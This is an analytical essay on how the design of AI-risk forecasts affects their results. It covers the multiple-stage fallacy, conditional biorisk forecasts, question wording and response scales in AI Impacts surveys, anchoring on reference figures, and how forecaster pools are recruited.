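Some critics of Carlsmith's method think that long chains of premises produce total probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was an article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage would give a total below 2%. Trump passed the first four stages, and by Silver's reasoning he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

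Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting estimate for Trump might have been reasonable, but he objected to the estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already survived four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and the last two should have looked easier. A forecaster who doesn't raise the later probabilities to account for this will get an overall estimate that is too low.

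The effect can be large. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, controlling AI is hard, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true. In the second, it is easy, and each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world she is in should give the first premise 50%. If she gives the others 50% too, her probability that all six are true is 1.6%. But each premise that turns out to be true makes the hard world more likely, so her later probabilities should rise towards 90%. The correct probability for all six is almost 27%, about 17 times as high.

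Forecasters may also avoid probabilities near 100%. Six premises at 95% each multiply to 74%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80% for each gets 26%. A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's total leaves out any existential catastrophe that AI could cause without first doing $1 trillion of damage.

Defenders of decomposition reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error comes from the inputs. The Alignment Forum's page on the *Multiple stage fallacy* is also cautious about the objection. It calls the fallacy "purported" and describes the worry that a determined person can split almost any claim this way and reach a small number. A low final probability isn't by itself evidence of a mistake, since some events require several unlikely things to happen.

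As a precaution, Carlsmith's survey had the superforecasters assume, when judging each premise, that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment's version also described the objection and asked whether multiplying gave a very different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's account of the results doesn't tally the replies, but in the individual forecasts, most people's overall estimates were close to the product of their own six answers. Where the two clearly differed, the overall estimate was usually higher. One superforecaster's answers multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, and their overall estimate was 15%.

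These forecasters may have distrusted the chain and relied on their direct judgment, or they may have thought of a catastrophe that the premises didn't cover. Either explanation would support the critics. But there were only a few such cases, and the median total was still 1% after months of discussion.

The objection also poorly explains why the superforecasters' estimate differed from Carlsmith's, because he multiplied the same premises and got 5%. If long chains make totals too low, his total was probably too low as well. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was much higher. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

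The way a funder or organiser divides a problem can raise the total estimate as well as lower it. Splitting one route into more necessary steps tends to lower the estimate, for the reasons above. Listing more alternative routes tends to raise it, because people are reluctant to give any vivid scenario a probability close to zero. If forecasters give ten independent routes to disaster a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. A skeptical funder might naturally ask about the steps that must all occur before a disaster, while a worried one might ask about the different ways a disaster could happen. Either could shift the result without choosing the forecasters or disputing their answers. Also asking forecasters for a direct estimate of the same event, before they see the breakdown, would show how much difference the structure made.

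### AI and human-caused epidemics

In a chain, the organiser multiplies the conditional forecasts together at the end. It can also publish a conditional forecast on its own, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, could help people cause an epidemic. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

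| What the experts assumed | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models included measures against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers its developer has blocked. The screening would cover both customers and their orders. Together, the safeguards and screening would remove almost 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%.

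The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the figures as 0.3%, then 1.5%, then "close to baseline (0.4%)" with safeguards. The safeguards reduce the risk from 1.25%, the figure for a different scenario, though a reader would naturally assume they reduce it from 1.5%. This mistake makes little difference to the arithmetic, but the two scenarios assume different AI abilities, which call for different evidence. An AI system can do well on a written test of troubleshooting without enabling half of all novices to make a virus in a laboratory.

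The study is also open to criticism over its participants. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, which they had been told could take 5 to 15 hours.

### When the condition comes true

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. This seems to mean that the risk had become 1.5%, and news coverage described it in roughly those terms. That July, Perrigo (2025) wrote in *Time*'s *In the Loop* column that advances in AI could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago".

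The "could" is important because several things had changed between the forecast and the headline. The experts had estimated the risk in 2028, not the change from one year to the next. They had also made their 1.5% estimate when they thought the condition was unlikely to be met soon. Someone who imagines AI reaching that level by early 2026 may also imagine it advancing quickly in every other respect. If AI did reach that level but little else had changed, the same person might give a lower number.

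Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the institute. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. By then AI had passed the virology test, and the definition was slightly broader than the earlier one, but the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because these were mostly different kinds of participants and they may not all have known about the test result. Still, it suggests that readers shouldn't have replaced 0.3% with 1.5% as soon as the condition came true.

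The survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with access to LLMs completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27% and 12%, respectively. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

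Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters how high the risk would be if a future trial had different results. If 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. But the forecasters didn't expect such high success rates. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. A report that gave only the 1.3% would accurately quote their estimate but omit that they thought a 50% success rate improbable.

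### When a condition helps

Conditional forecasts are most useful to people who will know whether the condition has come true before they have to act. An AI company deciding what to do if its next model passes a virology test needs to know the risk if the model passes, not the average risk across all possible futures. A forecast made in advance also makes it harder for the company to lower its estimate of the danger once it has a product to sell.

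Conditional forecasts are also useful when the condition is a choice that somebody can make. For a government considering compulsory screening, the important comparison in the biology study is between the 1.25% annual risk without the two safeguards and the 0.4% risk with them. Both figures assume the same AI ability, so the difference of 0.85 percentage points estimates the safeguards' combined effect. As with mask mandates, this works only if forecasters hold everything else equal. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the reduction amounts to at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. A government that controlled only one safeguard would still need separate forecasts for each.

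The deaths could be far higher, since 100,000 is a minimum. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by individuals acting alone. If AI made an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with planning, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That is another increase of 0.85 points, but the paper puts it at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the paper and gave similar medians, with a lot of uncertainty. A government can use figures like these to compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost, as long as it also considers how likely AI is to gain the ability. If that chance is only 20%, the benefit is about a fifth as large.

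Conditional forecasts are less useful to a foundation dividing its budget between AI and nuclear weapons. If it compares the risk from AI, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, with the unconditional risk from nuclear weapons, the comparison unfairly favors AI. The foundation needs unconditional forecasts of both risks, or also a forecast of how likely AGI is to arrive by 2070.

### Finding a missing condition

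Headlines tend to omit a forecast's conditions because "1.5%" is shorter than the scenario it depends on. The best place to look for a condition is the original question, especially in words such as "if", "assuming" or "given". Dates can have conditions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median year for AGI, but only assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

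A comparison such as "five times more likely" is another warning sign, because readers also need to know the original risk and what changed. A forecaster's overall risk can't be smaller than the chance of the condition multiplied by the risk if the condition is met. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% under the condition must therefore think the condition has at most a 20% chance of happening (0.3 ÷ 1.5). Medians from a group needn't follow this rule exactly, but a very large ratio between the two risks usually means the forecasters thought the condition was unlikely when they answered.

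The baseline also includes some chance that the condition comes true, so it differs from the risk if the condition fails. If an expert had given the virology scenario a 10% chance, her 0.3% baseline would be a weighted average of a 1.5% risk if the scenario happened and a risk of about 0.17% if it didn't. The scenario would then make the risk nine times as high, although the headline figure would still be a fivefold increase.

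An organiser can prevent most of these misunderstandings by putting the condition, its estimated probability and the baseline in the same sentence as the conditional forecast. For the virology scenario, that sentence would also have to include the year 2028 and the threshold of 100,000 deaths. A newspaper would probably shorten such a clumsy sentence, but the organiser's version would still state the condition.

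## Wording, response scale and reference figures

After choosing an event and a date, an organiser still has to word the question, choose the form of the answer and decide which other estimates forecasters will see. These decisions can change the results greatly. In the survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, a new answer box and a short list of examples lowered the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

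### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the tournament's experts and superforecasters. When it first asked for percentages, the graduates' median for extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They answered by filling in X in "1 in X".

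| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost would reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

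The low answer isn't obviously the better one, since it makes the end of humanity less likely than a given baby becoming president. The tournament's superforecasters gave natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, a 0.0043% chance of ending humanity by 2100, about 650 times the graduates' figure for all causes together. Most of the graduates probably had no settled probability in mind and worked one out from what was on the page, in which case neither survey measured a belief they already held.

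The experiment also changed several things at once. The event was the same in both surveys, but the scale and the examples differed, and people were answering for the second time. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique of a later survey by the institute, nevertheless cites the experiment as a case where the wording of a question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000.

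Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One thought the scale had most of the effect, because people encounter odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounded low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounded high. Another suspected the examples, many of which were very unlikely events, and proposed a test. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see odds for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Adding two more groups, one for each remaining combination of scale and examples, would let an organiser measure the two effects separately.

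### Whether experts would answer the same way

The public's answers matter less to policy than those of experts and superforecasters, and the institute asked those two groups only for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the team had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament but not much about this effect, and that its size had surprised them. The employee expected it to be weaker among tournament participants. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

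The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of nearly a million could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would be right about both groups and the published figures would still be far too high. For AI extinction, these drops would turn the superforecasters' median of 0.38% into about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' median of 3% into about 1 in 333,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, and the tournament's best-known finding, that the experts were more worried, would no longer hold.

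Some evidence supports the employee's view. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so a percentage scale did not stop them from giving a tiny number when they thought one was right. Their 0.38% for 2100 therefore looks like a considered answer. There is less evidence about the experts. Their answers varied more, and some were extremely low. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows AI experts putting the chance of extinction in the next five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. People who disagree by a factor of ten billion may well be using the scale differently, as well as holding different opinions.

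### Research on very small probabilities

The institute's employee said in 2023 that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that a project to study it was under way. In October 2025 the research group AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, still knew of only one observation of the odds effect. The best evidence on response scales comes from more ordinary questions.

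In one experiment, researchers asked people for probabilities and compared the answers with their health and health behaviour. They randomly assigned respondents to type a number, mark a line running from 0% to 100%, or mark a similar line with a magnifier that opened when they clicked on it. Fewer people answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100% with either line than when typing, especially among those less comfortable with numbers. Answers in all three formats were related to how people behaved, and where the formats differed, the lines seemed slightly better. This suggests that some of the round numbers in surveys come from the answer box. The experiment gives little guidance on questions where the true answer could be one in a million, because there is no behaviour or outcome to compare those answers with.

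Checking forecasters' skill with tiny probabilities is slow even when outcomes are available. An organiser needs thousands of resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 is right or should have said 1 in 10,000. Among 3,000 such questions, it would expect three events if the forecaster is right and 0.3 if the lower figure is correct.

Forecasters can compare risks instead of entering a number. The organiser asks whether extinction is more or less likely than an event with a known probability, then picks a rarer or more common event depending on the reply. The range from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million covers about 6.7 orders of magnitude. If each comparison halves the remaining range, five comparisons narrow it to about 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. But the first comparison could influence later answers, so the organiser would need to start different people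 at different points. A reader of the institute's plans also suggested testing each forecaster's grasp of small probabilities and giving more weight to those who did well. This would help only if skill with risks such as lightning strikes carries over to AI.

### Wording tests in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has built wording experiments into its surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Random subsets of participants received different versions of many questions, so large differences between their answers should come from the versions rather than from who answered.

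Every respondent estimated the probability of "extremely bad" long-run effects from advanced AI, with human extinction as the example. Each also received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
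| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last row has the highest probability, but it should be no higher than the one in the second row, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

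The medians also exaggerate the difference. Respondents favour round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or above. Between the second row and the fourth, that share rose by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The 100-year limit lowered the share by six points, which is less likely to be chance, but the median did not move. An organiser who reports only medians can therefore make a small difference look like a doubling and hide a larger one.

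Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The last column is from a survey AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, as reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

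| Machines can do | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on tasks and 774 answered the question on occupations, and the combined forecast for occupations was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Only the question on tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably made their forecasts later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of sensitivity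 to how questions are asked among the main limitations of expert surveys.

The third test varied whether respondents estimated years or probabilities. Half of them received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability for each. For machines able to do every task, the first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2040 and the second group's in 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when the release of ChatGPT changed many people's expectations.

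The gap went in the same direction in all three surveys. One possible reason is that people asked for the year of a 90% chance have to accept that the event will almost certainly happen, while people asked about fixed dates can give low probabilities to all of them. The dates offered may also suggest a sensible range. Whatever the reason, a funder that wants a date for its strategy document can get either 2040 or 2057 from equally qualified people by choosing the form of the question, or 2116 if it asks about jobs.

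Some wording changes made no difference. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an additional example, about bias in AI systems, before they said how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Their answers matched those of the other half, so the researchers combined them.

### The survey published in September 2026

The latest results are already dated, because the researchers collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio, they sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

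Across the same three versions, the share of respondents answering 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%. This increase, again four or five points, was just enough to take the share past half and raise the median, so a newspaper could reasonably report that researchers' estimate of the danger had doubled. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but the share giving at least 10% describes the change better than the median does.

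### Criticism of the extinction question

In January 2024, several news outlets ran headlines on the 2023 survey results saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed this, and other critics have criticized the survey's questions, sample and funding. Grace, who leads the surveys, answered many of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025.

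Grace concedes that none of the questions is about extinction alone, because the organisers wanted to include any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity. So nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. She also accepts that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind from "disempowerment", which makes the shortened wording in headlines misleading. The tournament's AI experts, who forecast extinction by itself, gave a median of 3%.

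She is more confident that the result doesn't depend on the exact phrasing, because all four questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. The result is robust to the changes the researchers made, but every question asked for a percentage and either paired extinction with a broader outcome or gave it as an example of one. No version asked for odds or asked about extinction alone, the two changes most likely to lower the figure.

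Critics have also suggested that people who write 5% may mean something much smaller, such as 0.01%. Grace replies that people with such a small number in mind would enter 0% or 1%. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier poll of Americans that partly supports her. The most common answer on AI extinction by 2100 was about 1%, as would be expected from people who think the risk negligible, while the median was around 15%. On this account, people who overstate a tiny risk still answer near the bottom of the scale, so their error doesn't change the median.

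The college graduates' answers are a problem for Grace's argument. Their median for extinction from all causes was 5% on one occasion and 1 in 15 million on another, so people did give 5% when they would have given a tiny number in a different format. Grace replies that the effect is surprising and that nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more trustworthy. Both points are fair, but many people may still have no stable number to report in any format. The surveys contain a hint of this. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace uses this to show that worried people did not inflate the result by volunteering in larger numbers, and it is good evidence for that. But it would also fit if 5% is simply what people write when they think something is unlikely but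 can't rule it out.

Her last argument is that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. If reflection made people realise they had meant one in a million, those respondents should have given lower ones. This would be stronger evidence if the organisers had chosen at random who thought about the subject at length, because people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time on it.

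Grace doubts that the survey is biased to please its funders. She says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that she spent much of what she raised on paying respondents, to increase the response rate and so reduce bias. It would have made little sense for the team to pay about $100,000 for a more representative sample and then bias the answers, and there is no sign that it did. It is more useful to ask whether people who share the funders' interests would naturally write "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and whether a funder with a different worry would have written a different question.

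### Reference figures in the question documents

Organisers usually give forecasters background reading, and in the 2022 tournament it included earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One reader of the working paper listed seven of them: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Such figures could cause anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to drift towards a number they have just seen, even if it deserves little weight.

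A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others treated two estimates mentioned in the documents, Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith, as the highest a reasonable person could give and were reluctant to exceed them. Ord's 10% was for existential catastrophe over a century, a broader event than extinction by 2100, so it was the wrong upper limit for forecasts of extinction.

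Another tournament participant recalled that perhaps one person in eight in their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own numbers. This participant thought the experts' medians resembled those of earlier surveys mainly because similar people had taken part in the surveys and the tournament.

The superforecasters saw the same documents and gave a median of 0.38%. This was far below five of the seven figures, above the 0.05%, and within the "0 to 10%" range, which is wide enough to include almost any answer. If the list had an upward influence, their forecasts would have been even lower without it. No one can tell how much lower, because every participant had access to the same list.

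The choice of a list of reference figures could change forecasts substantially. For illustration, suppose a forecaster gives 30% weight to a reference figure and 70% to her own view, and averages the two on a logarithmic scale. If her own view is 0.5%, she will answer 1% after seeing a reference figure of 5%, but 0.25% after seeing one of 0.05%. A forecaster whose own view is 22% will answer about 14% after seeing the 5% figure. Showing everyone the same reference figure thus brings low and high answers closer together, and an organiser might mistake the result for agreement.

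Moving somewhat towards a published estimate is reasonable, since Ord and Carlsmith had both spent a long time on the question. But it is hard to know how many independent opinions a list contains. The reader who compiled the seven figures thought that most came from people connected with effective altruism, whose views may come from the same sources. Four estimates of 5% could then look like a consensus but carry about as much information as one.

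Forecasters can find reference figures even when the organiser provides none. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reported the 10% median published in September 2026 alongside interviews in which one AI researcher compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss and another put it at 10% or more. Researchers who read such coverage before the next survey will have these numbers in mind when they answer.

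### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, the FTX Future Fund published its own probabilities and offered to pay for arguments that changed them. It set thresholds above and below each figure.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI leads to extinction or drastically reduces humanity's potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
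| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An entry that moved the fund past a threshold could win $500,000, and larger moves could win up to $1.5 million. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest closed.

The tournament's organisers later put the fund's position at a 5.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and its lower threshold at 1.4%. Both figures follow from the table. A straight line between 20% in 2043 and 60% in 2100 gives a 39% chance of AGI by 2070, and 15% of that is 5.8%. The same steps with the lower thresholds give a 19.5% chance of AGI and a 1.4% chance of catastrophe.

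The fund paid for changes to its estimate in either direction, so it was hardly buying a particular answer. It also stated its own beliefs, which forecasters and readers usually have to guess. But its 15% estimate became the contest's starting point. A critic who thought the risk was 0.1% had to persuade judges who started at 15%, and would probably have aimed for the nearest threshold. The same essay would have looked moderate in a contest run by a fund that started at 1%.

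One question in Good Judgment's later review closely follows the first claim in the table, perhaps because the Future Fund helped plan the review. The superforecasters' answer was 6%, one percentage point below the lower threshold, even with a deadline of 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, almost the same as the fund's implied 39%. This suggests that they disagreed with the fund about how dangerous AGI would be, but hardly at all about when it would arrive.

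### Measuring the effect of wording

The most reliable remedy is to assign question wordings at random. The organiser writes two or three defensible versions of the main question, including one that asks for odds, and gives each to a randomly chosen part of the group. AI Impacts can do this easily with thousands of respondents, but a tournament can do it too. If 80 superforecasters are split into two groups of 40, and a typical forecaster is within a factor of ten of the group's centre, a tenfold effect would be obvious and a threefold one barely detectable. A panel of twenty is too small for this, but the organiser can ask everyone two versions some weeks apart, with half the panel starting on each, then show people their two answers and ask them to explain any large difference.

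Forecasters should give a first answer before they see anyone else's number, including the funder's. The 2022 tournament began with a stage where people forecast alone, but keeping forecasters apart is not enough if the question document already contains seven estimates. An organiser could collect a quick forecast, release the documents, collect a second forecast and publish both medians. Readers could then see how far the documents moved the group and judge whether the change was learning or anchoring. If the reading list is long, the organiser could show each person a random selection of its estimates.

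The organiser should then report the results in full. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction "depending on how we asked". The abstract also gives both 2047 and 2116, which makes it hard to quote one date without noticing the other. An organiser should likewise give every version of its headline number, and decide in advance which will come first. When versions differ by a factor of two, as with the four questions on extreme outcomes, a range is an adequate summary. The college graduates' answers, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differed by a factor of 750,000. An average of them would be meaningless, so the organiser should report that the survey failed to produce an estimate.

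## Choosing who forecasts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites two computer scientists with opposite views of AI. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. Almost any definition of an AI expert would include both, so the median expert forecast depends on how many people with each view the organiser recruits.

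### Routes into a participant pool

Organisers mostly recruit through open calls, referrals, fixed lists or track records, and often combine these. An open call is cheap and can reach good forecasters whom nobody would have thought to invite, but most people who respond already care about the subject. A commenter on *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post that found none of the aggregate forecasts of existential risk reliable, noted that people more interested in these risks are more likely to take part in forecasting them. The organiser can't measure this effect, because nobody knows how many people saw the call and ignored it.

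Asking people who know the field for referrals is a quick way to find participants who argue a position well. However, people tend to nominate those they know and respect, who often share their views.

An organiser can also take a fixed list, known as a sampling frame, and invite everyone on it or a random selection. AI Impacts does this with researchers who have published machine-learning papers. The organiser then knows how many people declined, but the choice of list determines who counts as an expert. Someone can publish a good paper on image recognition without considering whether AI could end civilisation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly worried that some of the 2022 tournament's AI experts might just be people who make robot arms.

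An organiser who recruits by track record, which seems the most objective route, still has to choose between forecasters with good records. Commenters on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* and under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record that rates the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does. One commenter conceded that this was a tiny sample, confounded by social ties between the forecasters. Still, groups with good records can disagree about AI, and their scores on short-range questions won't show which group is right about 2100.

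### How the 2022 tournament found its experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began recruiting with a short online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers described a project, led by psychologist Phil Tetlock's research team, to forecast "potential predictors of existential risk", and asked interested people for an email address. People who don't take existential risk seriously had little reason to fill in the form.

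According to the working paper, the organisers also contacted groups that work on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two independent analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. The organisers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate, and 15 were generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity. Some were well-published researchers and others were graduate students.

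Independent raters make it harder for an organiser to call someone an expert because of their opinions. But they can judge only the people who apply, so they can't correct for experts who chose not to apply after seeing the subject.

Some participants had doubts about the superforecasters, who made up the other half of the pool. One believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, but did not think they were one. Another had the impression that superforecasters had not been selected very strictly. Both recollections come from blog comments, so they are weak evidence.

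### Links to effective altruism

The working paper acknowledges that the expert sample drew heavily on the effective altruism community, where many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42% of the 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the 89 superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

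An appendix warns that the people who signed up can't be taken as representative of experts in their fields. A commenter under the announcement predicted that most readers would forget this caveat, and thought the organisers should have discussed the specific ways the experts were likely to be unrepresentative.

Meetup attendance could have affected the AI experts' median forecast a lot or not at all. Suppose 13 of the 32 AI experts had attended a meetup, the same proportion as among all the experts. If those 13 gave the highest forecasts, leaving them out would lower the median from the midpoint of the 16th and 17th lowest forecasts to the 10th lowest. If attendance was unrelated to their forecasts, leaving them out would make little difference. The most useful breakdown is therefore the AI experts' median with and without attendees, published beside the 3% for extinction. It would not show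 whether attending meetups makes people more worried or whether people who are already worried are more likely to attend.

The tournament's forecasts of nuclear extinction suggest that affiliation isn't the whole explanation. As another commenter pointed out, the nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For extinction from AI, the experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. People in effective altruism usually consider nuclear war a much smaller threat to humanity's survival than AI. Toby Ord, whose estimates are well known there, gave it a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century. If the movement's views had driven the experts' answers, the nuclear experts' median should have been close to the superforecasters'. Perhaps people who spend their careers on a danger come to think it larger than outsiders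 do, or they know something outsiders don't.

### Who dropped out

During the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the article with the working paper, counts 72 superforecasters and 39 experts among the finishers, which matches the dropout rates. The superforecasters' share of participants rose from 53% at the start to 65% at the end.

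The workload probably explains much of this. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten most of what they had read. Experts had to fit an unfamiliar task around their jobs, whereas superforecasters had chosen this kind of work before.

One commenter suggested that the experts who signed up for the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since spending months forecasting the end of the world is an odd commitment for an academic. This openness might also make them more receptive to arguments for AI catastrophe. To test this, the commenter proposed giving every participant a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields with similar demands on their time. A participant who had stayed to the end gave more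 ordinary reasons, such as keeping a promise and wanting the money.

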